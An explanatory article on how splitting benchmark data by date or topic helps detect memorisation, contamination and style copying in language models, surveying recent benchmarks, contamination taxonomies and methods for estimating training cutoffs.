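# Splitting benchmark data by date and by research topic to detect memorisation and style copying in language models

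## What a benchmark score is made of, and why the way data are split matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Researchers run a model on the tasks and report the share it answers correctly as its score. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, and outsiders use them to judge how fast the field is progressing. Both uses assume that a model that does well on the benchmark would do about as well on similar tasks outside it.

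Machine learning researchers have long protected that assumption by dividing data in two. A model learns from the training set, and its developers use the test set only for scoring. This division is hard to keep for large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, because they are trained in stages that different people often control. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses a broad collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Outsiders usually know little about what went into pretraining. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes the training data of its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and other sources, such as synthetic data from other models.

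Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date after which they say a model's training data contain nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 as the cutoff for a model released on 1 September 2026. It also lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is solid and detailed. The two dates are the same for this model, but they can differ. Researchers who measure where a model's knowledge of a given kind of material ends may find a third date, the effective cutoff.

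### Three routes to one score

Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model can tell from two 2021 abstracts, both about making neural networks smaller, which paper later received more citations. The right answer is paper A. The model might choose A because A's method works on any network without retraining, so many groups could use it. The benchmark is meant to measure this kind of judgement. But the model might instead choose A because its training text included a 2024 survey that describes A's method as standard. This is memorisation, which means producing an answer by recalling training text instead of working it out. The model might also choose A because A's abstract opens with a bold claim and says the code will be released, and abstracts like that usually belonged to the more cited paper in the training examples. This is style mimicry, which means scoring well by reproducing or recognising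 how good answers read, without the judgement behind them.

Judgement, recall and stylistic cues can all produce the same score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 such pairs, so that guessing would get about 50 right. A model that uses judgement and picks correctly seven times in ten scores 70. A model with no judgement that recalls the answer to 40 pairs and guesses on the other 60 also scores about 70, because it gets about 30 of its guesses right. So does a model that notices a revealing phrase in 80 pairs, follows it to the right answer in 60 of them, and guesses on the remaining 20.

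If all three models are then tested on 100 new pairs about papers that appeared after training ended, the model that relied on recall drops to 50. The model with judgement stays near 70, but so does the one that relies on phrasing, at least until researchers change how they write abstracts or the test moves to a field with different writing conventions. These figures are invented, and real models combine recall, judgement and phrasing, so their scores seldom drop this neatly.

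Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built a benchmark of this kind, SciJudgeBench, from 2.1 million papers. They paired only papers from the same field and period, so that a model could not score well just by picking older papers or papers from busier fields.

### Why a random split fails

Contamination means that a model's training data included test items, their answers or text that gives the answers away. The usual way to separate training and test material is a random split, which divides a dataset by chance so that both parts have the same mix of dates and topics. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares random splits with training on earlier data and testing on later data, and finds random splits adequate for typical benchmark datasets that have no time structure. As a check, it repeats the comparison on 92 currency-price datasets, where past prices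 should not help predict later ones, and the two methods agree.

Datasets of research papers, code or news contain related items. Papers from the same months, for example, share topics, authors and phrasing, and they discuss one another. If a random split puts paper A in the test set and a follow-up by the same group in the training set, the follow-up may report in its opening lines that everyone now uses A's method. In a dataset of paired papers, A can appear in both the training and test sets, paired with a different competing paper in each.

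A random test set resembles the training set. In the citation-prediction data of *LLM4Impact* (2026), the median paper had five citations after five years in both the training set and the random test set. In a separate test set of papers from 2018 to 2020, the median was six. A model that had only learned the typical citation count from its training data would look better calibrated on the random test set than on the later one.

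The choice of split can have a large effect on scores. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) trained several classifiers on financial news with both a random split and a split by date, keeping the set sizes and input features the same. It scored them with a correlation measure that gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Depending on the classifier, the random-split score was between about 1 and 6.5 times the date-split score, and richer input features widened the gap. These ratios need some care because the date-split scores were all close to zero (the best was 0.060), and a tiny denominator inflates any ratio. The near-zero scores are more informative than the ratios because they show that most of what the classifiers had learned did not carry over to later news.

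The same thing happens in language models, where it is harder to notice. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on a random half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, using worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy on the held-out half rose from 66.0% to 87.3%, almost the same as on the trained half (87.9%). Olmo 3's score on a related benchmark of detective stories stayed at about 28%, even though a large gain on held-out items is usually taken to mean that a model has become much better at reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalisation for a gain that extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not beyond it.

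Their control is weak because Olmo 3 already scored near chance on the detective stories. The effect also varies by benchmark. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, training on half the items added 16.6 points on that half and only 2.4 on the rest. Still, the MuSR result shows that a random half of a benchmark can be too similar to the other half to test more general ability.

### The case for testing on later text

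The alternative is a date split, in which a model is trained on items from before a chosen date and tested on items from after it. Machine translation researchers were already arguing for this in 2010, but it was still the exception when *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) made the general case for language models. They pointed out that text is a time series rather than a set of independent samples, so a model trained on earlier text should be tested on later text. They gave two reasons. First, people use language models on text that does not exist yet at training time, so testing on old text overstates how well the models will do. Second, when training and test data overlap in time, parts of the test can end up in the pretraining data unnoticed.

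Their main experiment compared two models of the same design, with 287 million parameters each and equal amounts of training text. One learned from documents up to September 2017. The control model's training set also included documents from 2018 and 2019. Both then had to predict the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, none of which was in either training set. The measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(wordᵢ | the words before it) )

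Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 20 words at each step. On one news collection, the model with older data scored 22.45 and the control scored 21.11. The scores were 23.07 and 21.38 on scientific abstracts, and 21.33 and 18.38 on a larger news collection, where the model with older data was 16% worse. The gap widened as the test months got further from the end of the training period. Making the model 60% larger lowered perplexity overall but did not slow the deterioration over time.

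This evidence supports the first reason better than the second. Neither model had trained on the test documents, so leaked items cannot explain the gap. Training on text from the same period was enough to produce it. This legitimate advantage on material from near a model's cutoff is known as the recency effect, and on a graph of scores by date it can look just like contamination. The recency effect also depends on the task. When Lazaridou and colleagues gave models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them, a model trained on data to the end of 2008 did as well as one trained on data to the end of 2009.

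They could also vouch for their date split because they had trained both models from scratch and chosen every document. Most researchers today test or fine-tune a language model that someone else pretrained.

### What a split of the fine-tuning data leaves open

Because of that change, there are now two questions to ask about a fine-tuned model's score, and people often confuse them. One is whether the model generalises beyond its fine-tuning set, and the other is whether the underlying model saw the test items in pretraining. Splitting the fine-tuning data, by whatever rule, addresses only the first. Suppose a group fine-tunes a public model on citation pairs from up to 2022 and tests it on pairs from 2023. The group can prove that no 2023 pair is in the fine-tuning set. But if the public model's pretraining data run to 2025, they may contain every test paper, along with two years of other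 people's remarks on which ones mattered.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) list data leakage among the common pitfalls of security research with language models. They note that researchers can easily keep training and test sets separate when they train a model themselves, but a foundation model trained by others may already have been trained on part of the test set. More than a fifth of the 72 papers they reviewed from leading security and software engineering conferences had a problem with data leakage. When they put 20% of the test data into the fine-tuning set, F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, rose by roughly 0.08 to 0.11.

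There is also evidence that models see test questions during pretraining. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models straight from pretraining, before any fine-tuning for users) by giving them a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them write past the answer. Some went on to produce other questions from the same test set, with the reference answers, though none of these were in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, in this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is deliberately harsh, since a model might have solved some of those items anyway. A group that fine-tuned ERNIE would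 inherit the whole problem, however carefully it split its own data.

Researchers can investigate pretraining exposure in a few ways. One is a membership test, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Another is to compare the model with a clean control model, which cannot have seen the test outcomes. The simplest is to set the split date at or after the model's pretraining cutoff. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, where they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas would work better in experiments. They split the training and test pairs at 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's cutoff. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the later pairs from about 52% to 77%. The fine-tuning pairs could not have contained the test outcomes, and neither could the pretraining text if the stated cutoff is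 right.

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models on papers from up to 2024 and also tested them on 904 pairs from 2025, where their larger Qwen3 model improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. That is good evidence of generalisation to later papers. Whether pretraining had already covered those papers depends on Qwen3's cutoff, not on the end date of the fine-tuning set.

### Contamination sorted by the defence it defeats

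So far, contamination has meant only that a test item appears in the training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide it into five types according to which defence each one gets past. Their central claim is that keeping a test set private, the defence most people think of first, stops only one of the five.

The citation task can illustrate each type of contamination. Contamination is direct if the pair itself, with its answer, was in the training data. Paraphrases and translations also count, because exposure is direct whenever holding out the benchmark would have prevented it. Contamination is derivative if the benchmark stayed private but the model trained on the citation database behind it. It is temporal if the task is to predict a paper's citation count from its abstract and the training data run past the date when the count became known. It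 is distributional if the pair is new and nothing has leaked, but similar pairs are so common in the training data that the model can answer from a familiar pattern. Style mimicry fits this type best. Contamination is acquired if the model finds the answer during the test, for instance by looking up the papers on the web.

The table shows how date splits and topic splits deal with each of these types. Topic splits test on research topics or fields absent from training. Angulo and colleagues list date splits as a remedy for the temporal type, and the other verdicts on splits follow from their definitions.

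| Type | What reaches the model | Listed remedy | Could a date split stop it? | Could a topic split stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | Hold the item out | Yes, if the item is newer than the cutoff | Only in fine-tuning data |
| Derivative | The documents behind the item | Track sources; write items that need several | Yes, if the documents are newer too | Only in fine-tuning data |
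| Temporal | The outcome | Ask about outcomes still open at the cutoff | Yes, if the outcome came later | Only in fine-tuning data |
| Distributional | The pattern that items share | Alter or regenerate items | No | Partly, if the pattern belongs to one field |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Isolate the run; review transcripts | No | No |

The date-split column involves three different dates. A question written last week about a 2015 case report is a new item with an old source, so splitting by the question's date prevents direct contamination but not derivative contamination. Topic splits have a different limit, because a researcher can leave immunology out of a fine-tuning set but cannot remove it from a model that someone else has pretrained. But a topic split can expose habits that a date split misses, such as a way of writing abstracts that signals success in one field but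 not in another.

Acquired contamination happens during a run, so no choice of test items prevents it. Wen and colleagues' system could search for papers, so they limited the search to papers from before 1 June 2024. Without that limit, the system could have looked up the results it was supposed to predict.

The taxonomy is new, and there is little evidence that other people can apply it. Two outside coders used it on 29 documents, mostly developers' reports on their models and benchmark papers, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance. On temporal contamination, they mostly agreed that a document had nothing to report. In the full set of 38 documents, 8% fully described a control for temporal contamination and none covered all five types. Angulo and colleagues want every published score to include a record of which types its authors controlled for, with "unknown" as an acceptable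 entry. They think "unknown" will often be the accurate entry for temporal contamination in a closed model, because the developer states the cutoff and outsiders cannot check it against the data.

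## How a split by publication date is built

To build a date split, researchers have to date the items, remove duplicates, choose a boundary date, sometimes leave a gap beside it, and keep models from accessing later documents during the test. They then have to check whether the test items are newer than each model they evaluate. Two teams that released benchmarks in 2026 followed much the same steps, but one ended up with a test set newer than every model it evaluated, while the other had to add a small extra set to come close.

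*AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,920 prediction tasks from CRISPR screens. In these experiments, biologists alter thousands of genes and record which alterations change something about the cell, such as whether it survives a drug. A model reads a description of the screen and produces a ranked list of the 100 genes most likely to affect what the screen measures.

In *RATIO*, Sharon and Hope (2026) searched computer science papers for sentences that open with a phrase such as "to address this issue". They removed the phrase and paired each sentence with the one before it. A search model gets the earlier sentence and has to find its partner among about 404,000 candidates. Depending on the phrase, the partner responds to a problem, generalises a statement or gives a concrete example of it.

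### Dating each item by its first appearance

The relevant date is the day an item, or any text that gives away its answer, first became public. Databases often record a later date. Computer scientists commonly post a paper as a preprint months before they present it at a conference. Suppose a preprint appears in October 2024, the conference takes place in July 2025, and a benchmark's builders file the paper under July. The paper then appears to be too recent for the training data of a model with a January 2025 cutoff, but that data may include the preprint.

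*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs this risk. In one of its tasks, a model sees four papers from a 2025 computational linguistics conference and picks the one that will collect the most citations. Ye, Chen and colleagues dated the papers by conference and describe no search for earlier preprints. The four papers always come from the same conference and year, which is meant to give them equal time to collect citations. But a paper that was online half a year before the other three would have had more time, and a model that recognised it from training would have a clue to the answer.

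A careful builder uses the earliest date found for each item on preprint servers, submission sites and code repositories. If a record gives only a year, the builder assumes the first day of that year when considering the item for the test set and the last day when considering it for the training set. Items that could fall on either side of the cutoff are then left out of the benchmark instead of being put on the wrong side.

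### Duplicates, the boundary and the gap

Duplicates undermine a date split because copies can carry different dates. A preprint from 2024 and its journal version from 2025 would put the same text on both sides. Sharon and Hope therefore removed repeated pairs before splitting the data. De Brouwer and colleagues found 32 screens that appeared to be duplicates, because their descriptions matched those of other screens in every field, and merged them into 16 tasks. A merged task went into the test set if any of its screens belonged to the test period. This rule keeps results from the test period out of the training data, but a merged test task may contain older results that a language model has read. Only two of the 334 tasks in the main test set are of this kind.

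Many of the other tasks are also related, because one screen can yield up to three: one for genes whose alteration raises the measured trait, one for genes whose alteration lowers it, and one for both groups together. All three share a publication date, so a split by year keeps them on the same side, whereas a random split might separate them.

Builders then choose the boundary, trading off the test set's freshness against its size. Sharon and Hope trained on papers from 2015 to 30 September 2025, used October to December 2025 for validation (choosing settings during development), and tested on papers from 1 January to 5 May 2026. An earlier boundary would have put evaluation papers into the period that the models' pretraining probably covered. A shorter test period would have left too few generalisations, the rarest kind of pair, which make up only 1,410 of the 109,509 test pairs.

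Some tasks also need a gap between the training and test periods. Suppose a model learns to predict how many citations a paper has two years after publication, and the training papers run to December 2022. The last training labels then count citations up to December 2024. If the test papers start in January 2023, the training labels already reflect which topics became popular in 2023 and 2024, which is part of what the model should forecast. Leaving two years between the last training paper and the first test paper removes the overlap. Tasks whose answers never change after publication, such as RATIO, don't need this gap. RATIO's validation quarter already separates the training papers from the test papers by three months. Sharon and Hope wanted that interval to be short because computer science topics drift.

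### Keeping later documents out of reach

Builders also have to stop the model from looking up later documents, as Wen and colleagues did with a date limit on searches. A frozen copy of the permitted documents is safer than a date filter on a live search, because people edit web pages without changing the date at the top.

Ye and colleagues ran each model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with the network switched off. The model could read a frozen copy of a listed set of files and analyse them with Python, but it could not add to them. When they drew 200 older papers for an extra test, they removed those papers from the files, which would otherwise have contained the answers.

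Even so, the frozen evidence may include later information. Their appendix dates it to January 2025, but their description of the citation task says that models see older papers' citation counts as of October 2025. Those counts don't reveal the answers directly, but if a 2024 paper on some topic gained many citations during 2025, test papers on the same topic probably did too. Freezing has to cover every number in the files as well as the list of documents.

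### Comparing the test dates with each model

The last step is to compare the test dates with each model's training cutoff and release date. Stated cutoffs can be wrong, so the release date gives the stronger guarantee. A developer cannot have trained a model on text first published after the model's release, unless the developer has since updated the model under the same name.

RATIO meets this stricter standard because all its test papers appeared after the public release of every model evaluated. That claim depends on the publication dates in the underlying database. The recorded date would be too late for a paper listed under February 2026 that was already online as a preprint in mid-2025.

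In pilot experiments, Sharon and Hope also tried splits that ignored dates, including one that divided the pairs by their linking phrase, and scores were substantially higher. They consider this consistent with the models having seen the test texts in pretraining. The scores could also be higher because the fine-tuning data resembled the test data more closely, as happens with any random split. They give no figures for the pilots, so it is hard to tell how much each explanation contributes. Fine-tuning still helped a great deal on the final date split. Their best search model placed the right sentence in its top ten for 40.0% of the problem sentences, up from 17.8% before fine-tuning. For sentences that called for a concrete example, the figure rose from 39.1% to 65.5%.

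De Brouwer and colleagues split AssayBench by publication date, with 1,349 training tasks from screens published before 2021, 218 validation tasks from 2021, and 334 test tasks from later years. This is a proper test on later data for methods that learn only from the training screens, but the split is too old for current large language models because most of the test screens came out well before those models finished pretraining. The team therefore added 19 screens from five publications that appeared between September 2025 and April 2026.

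Even these 19 are not equally safe for every model. Two of the five publications are preprints from December 2025, and the Qwen team released Qwen3.5, one of the models tested, in February 2026. Another is an article in *Nature*, and the work may have been public before the journal published it.

The scoring rule rewards a model for placing the strongest genes near the top of its list, and then corrects for luck:

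adjusted score = (raw score − expected score of a random ranking) / (1 − expected score of a random ranking)

A random ranking therefore gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

| Method | 334 later tasks | 19 newest screens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.157 | 0.111 | −29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.147 | 0.098 | −33% |
| Counting which genes mattered in similar training screens | 0.133 | 0.089 | −33% |
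| Neural network trained on the training screens | 0.057 | 0.066 | +17% |

De Brouwer and colleagues compare the language models with the neural network, which did not get worse on the newest screens, and suggest that part of the language models' advantage came from older literature in their training data. The counting method makes this less convincing, because it uses only the training screens and its score fell by as much as GPT-5.4's. The mix of experiments had changed. Of the 19 newest screens, 17 measure a molecular signal inside the cell, compared with about 12% of the main test set, and the counting method works best on screens of cell growth and survival.

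Better evidence for memorisation is that Gemini 3 Pro did better on screens from highly cited papers, and citation counts explained most of the apparent effect of publication year. More people write about highly cited papers, so the results have more chances to enter the training data. But highly cited screens may also be the ones that found the genes biologists expected, which would make them easier to predict without memorisation. Under either explanation, there is a lot of room for improvement, because using one run of an experiment to predict a repeat of it scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro.

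### Benchmarks that renew themselves

A fixed test set can end up in the training data of later models, so some builders replace theirs on a schedule. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) bases questions on recent mathematics competitions, news articles, datasets and paper abstracts, and mixes them with computer-generated puzzles. In one task, the model receives a recent abstract with typing errors added and must correct them without changing anything else. The abstract has to be new because a model that had memorised it could reproduce the original without spotting the errors.

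Each monthly update was meant to replace about a sixth of the questions, so the whole set would turn over in about six months. The maintainers replace the oldest and easiest tasks first and keep the newest questions private for a month. They limited the leaderboard to about 50 models to keep the monthly work manageable. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of record scores, analysed 58 models on 21 LiveBench datasets in seven categories, up from 40 models and 18 tasks in six categories in 2024. The top score in 2024 was 64.7%, by OpenAI's o1-preview.

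White and colleagues report that the ranking of models hardly changed over the first two updates, with rank correlations above 0.997, while average scores fell by about 1.2%. However, the first update added 90 questions to a set of about 900, and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000. Most of the questions were the same each time, so the rankings could hardly have changed much. Comparing two sets with no questions in common would be a better test of whether the ranking is stable.

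LiveBench replaces its questions over six months, which also leaves room for contamination. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has a training cutoff of June 2026 and was released on 1 September. If LiveBench kept exactly to its schedule, the questions in use on the release day would have come from the six monthly batches of March to August, four of which fall within the period covered by the model's training data. A user who wants an uncontaminated score for a new model has to score the most recent questions separately, and each monthly batch contains only about 170 of the 1,000 questions.

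Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, object to this whole approach because a newly published question may contain old knowledge. They also point out that renewing a benchmark takes human labour, and that two earlier self-renewing benchmarks, RealTimeQA and KoLA, had received few recent updates. Their own fully automated method looks for facts that changed after a model's cutoff.

The program starts from Wikidata, a public database in which each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, often with a start date. It groups the facts by subject and relation and sorts each group by date. If the object changed after the cutoff, as when Lionel Messi's team changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the program keeps the new fact. It discards cases where the object changed back to what it was before. It then finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article dated after the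 change, checks that the article's summary mentions both subject and object, and fills in a question template. Human checkers found about 97% of the answers correct.

However, the start date of a fact in the database, like a conference date, can be later than the date the information became public. Messi announced his move in June 2023 and joined the club in July. A newly elected president takes office weeks or months after the vote. The split is therefore less strict than Wu and colleagues suggest when they call the questions "strictly contamination-free".

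Most of the 12 models tested, up to GPT-4o, did worse on facts that changed after their cutoffs, although a few began to decline earlier. Every question came with the Wikipedia article that contained the answer, so a model didn't need to know the new fact, but it had to rely on the article over its own outdated memory. In a multiple-choice version, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5% across the test period, and its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Questions about facts from before the cutoff are easier because the article agrees with the model's memory. The test therefore measures how well a model reads a text that contradicts what it has learned, and measures little of its reasoning or judgement.

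### Questions about outcomes that come later

Another way to keep answers out of the training data is to ask about events that have not happened yet. Ye and colleagues built Proof of Time on this idea. They freeze the evidence at one date, ask for a prediction, and score it against the outcome at a later date. Besides citations, the tasks include predicting which papers will win conference awards, what professors will work on next, and how well AI models will score on other benchmarks.

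In the round Ye and colleagues published in January 2026, the outcomes for all but one task were already known when the models ran. The frozen evidence dated from January 2025, and the known outcomes from October and November of that year. The models' cutoffs and the closed sandbox together kept the answers from them. The remaining task, about the following year's benchmark records, had no scores yet. Ye and colleagues describe the project as late-stage work in progress.

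The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 55.8% of all questions correctly with up to 50 steps in the sandbox. Access to the files raised average accuracy by about ten points on citations and made little difference on awards. On the tasks about professors, the files raised accuracy from near zero to about two thirds, because the models could read each professor's earlier papers. Scores on the benchmark-record task were close to the maximum with or without the files, because the answers were ranges 20 points wide.

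Builders have to compare a model's training cutoff with the dates of the test items as well as the evidence. GPT-5.2 has a cutoff of 31 August 2025, so Ye and colleagues moved its evidence date to 1 September. But the citation questions concern papers from NAACL and ACL 2025, which had both ended by early August, and Ye and colleagues describe no separate set of test papers for this model. GPT-5.2 could have read those papers, and seen who won the awards at both conferences, during training. Its accuracy on awards was 28.7% for 2025 papers and only 3.5% for earlier ones. This gap is weak evidence of memorisation, because the accuracy of GPT-5 mini, which has an earlier cutoff, rose almost as much, from 8.6% to 32.0%.

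### What a date split costs

Recent material is scarce, so test sets are small. The 19 newest screens in AssayBench come from only five publications, and screens from one laboratory have a lot in common. Proof of Time has 200 questions in each of its citation tasks, 122 on awards in 2025, and nine in its smallest task, where a single answer moves the score by 11 points. For a model with accuracy p on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

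1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 questions and 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a five-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

Some labels, such as citation counts, also take time to become informative. Ye and colleagues left the papers of another 2025 conference, EMNLP, out of the citation task because the conference fell too close to November 2025, when they collected the counts. The ACL papers they kept had been out for little more than three months by conference date, which is too short for citations to tell us much about lasting influence. Waiting longer improves the label but weakens the split. A two-year citation count for a paper from December 2024 is complete only in December 2026, and by then current models will have cutoffs well after the paper appeared. Researchers can record a model's predictions now and score them in two years,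 but by then few people will still be using that model.

Difficulty also changes over time. Growth and survival screens fall from 70% of AssayBench's training tasks to 13% of its main test set, while infection screens rise from 3% to 32%. In the awards task of Proof of Time, seven of eleven models scored higher on the newer papers, three scored lower, and one got everything wrong in both periods. Memorisation should have produced higher scores on the older papers. Eight of the eleven models scored below 25% on those papers, the rate expected from picking one of the four award levels at random. A lack of memorised answers probably doesn't explain scores this low. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that testing after the cutoff removes exposure to the answers but does not make the two sets of papers equally hard.

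Finally, a date split works only for models whose training cutoff is earlier than the test data, and each new model has a later cutoff. The published results for AntiLeakBench use facts up to August 2024. The outcomes in Proof of Time end in November 2025, AssayBench's newest screens date from April 2026, and RATIO's test papers end on 5 May 2026. Claude Fable 5.1's June 2026 cutoff is later than all of them, even though RATIO's test set was about four months old when the model came out. These sets can no longer show that a new model has not seen the answers, but older models' scores on them remain valid, and the sets can still show whether fine-tuning on earlier papers carries over to later ones.

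Benchmark builders can collect new items, and De Brouwer and colleagues plan to add newly published screens every quarter. But scores on this quarter's screens are not directly comparable with scores on last year's, because the screens differ. Builders can solve this by running the old models on the new items, but only while those models remain available. The team had to use open models to compare successive generations, because companies had already withdrawn the older closed ones.

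## Finding out when a model's knowledge ends

A date split depends on an accurate training cutoff, and a developer may publish more than one cutoff date for a model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page for developers, gives May 2025 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff and August 2025 as its training cutoff, but the comparison table at the top shows only May. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for users, gives only August. A benchmark builder who copied the date from the table and tested the model on papers from June onwards would include up to three months of papers that the model may have trained on.

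Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to help researchers keep training and test data apart. A rough date is good enough for users, but a benchmark builder needs a date after which the training data contain nothing relevant.

### Why one date can mislead

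Training data come from many sources, which end at different times. NVIDIA (2026) documents this in unusual detail for Nemotron 3 Ultra, released on 4 June 2026. The pretraining data end in September 2025, but the data for later training stages, such as fine-tuning, run to May 2026. For pretraining, NVIDIA collected its Wikimedia text in April 2025 and crawled the code-sharing site GitHub in April and September 2025. Several collections of scientific papers are labelled "Legacy Download" instead of dated.

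RATIO's test papers date from January to early May 2026, which is after this model's pretraining data ends but within the period covered by its later training data. That later data may contain few of the papers, because much of it consists of generated exercises in mathematics, code and science. But a benchmark builder who checked only the pretraining date would miss the possible overlap.

Training data tend to contain little about the last months before a cutoff. People keep writing about an event for months or years, so data collected in August contain plenty of commentary on the previous winter and little on July. A model's knowledge therefore tends to fade over several months instead of stopping on one day. Web crawls also pick up old pages, so even a recent crawl contains a lot of old text.

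### Measuring the cutoff source by source

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced a way to measure the effective cutoff for each source separately. They define it as the date of the version of a source that the model fits best. For Wikipedia, they took 5,000 of the most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version, dropped the most extreme 2.5% of values at either end, and averaged the rest to get one figure, P, for each month. To compare the curves of different models, they rescaled P to run from 0 to 1:

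relative perplexity in month m = (P(m) − lowest P) / (highest P − lowest P)

The month with a score of 0 is the effective cutoff. For three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, it was March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet its perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from general web crawls, and the software that removes duplicates missed them because the copies differed slightly, sometimes only in spacing. Another model, FalconRW, had its lowest perplexity around January 2020. Its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model had learned from copies on other sites.

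The researchers could confirm these explanations only because the training data were public. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article by Ai2, which makes the open model OLMo, Marone says that the team analysed some closed models in the same way but could not verify the findings.

To split a benchmark by date, a builder needs to know the date of the newest text in the model's training data. The effective cutoff can be earlier, because it shows which versions of a text dominate that data. RedPajama fits 2019 Wikipedia text best, but it also trained on the 2023 copy. Its training data may therefore include the answer to a question about a change made to Wikipedia in 2022, three years after its measured cutoff.

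### LLMLagBench

Cheng and colleagues' method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which companies often do not provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) use ordinary questions instead. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story within each day. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then drafted about 8,400 questions from them. People checked every draft and kept 1,713, about seven a week, that nobody could reliably have answered before the news broke. For example, they kept a question about the date the actor Adan Canto died, but rejected questions such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

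Each tested model gets the same instruction to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 compares each answer with the reference and scores it 0, 1 or 2. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

To locate the boundary, Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in order of event date and run PELT, an algorithm that finds points where the average of a series shifts. In its usual form, it chooses the boundaries that minimise

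Σ (score − average score of its segment)² + β × number of boundaries

The first term falls whenever a boundary separates high scores from low ones. The second increases by a fixed penalty β with each boundary, so the algorithm adds one only if it lowers the first term by more than β. Nobody has to choose the number of boundaries in advance.

Many models have two boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4's average score is 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model may have had its main pretraining on data up to the first boundary, followed by a smaller update.

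Their own results give some reason to doubt this. Eleven models from nine companies have their first boundary between 19 and 26 February 2023, but nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same week. The questions may have become harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has much later data, fell from 1.46 in February 2023 to 0.68 in March and was back at 1.36 in May. Or many of the companies may have used the same public web data.

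Pęzik and colleagues have since added newer models to their online leaderboard. The table shows the leaderboard's newest model from each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral.

| Model and release | Stated training cutoff | Detected boundaries | Average score near the end (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 30 September 2024 | June and October 2024 | 0.51 in September 2024, 0.36 in October, 0.29 in November, 0.03 in December |
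| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | January 2025 | December 2024 | 1.57 in November 2024, 0.63 in December, 0.14 in January 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | August 2025 | August 2022 and January 2025 | 1.09 in January 2025, 0.62 in February, 0.46 in April, 0 in June |
| Mistral Large 2512, December 2025 | None | February 2023 and September 2024 | 0.71 in August 2024, 0.37 in September, 0.14 in October |

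Claude Opus 4.5's first boundary marks a drop from about 1.6 to 1.4, which is too small to mark the end of its knowledge. The second comes seven months before the end of its training data, and the model still answered some questions about April 2025. A benchmark builder who split the data at the detected date would test the model on months of text that it may have been trained on.

By contrast, GPT-5 scored above its later level for two months after its stated cutoff. With about 30 questions a month, 0.36 in October 2024 amounts to about five correct answers, compared with about one in a typical month of 2025. Lucky guesses could explain part of the difference, but so could training data from after the stated cutoff.

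Refusals can also hide what a model has learned, because a refusal scores no points even when the model could have answered correctly. LLMLagBench puts GPT-4o's boundary at the end of October 2023, and the model declined to answer 99% of the questions about later events. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, nearly three years before the date its developer gives.

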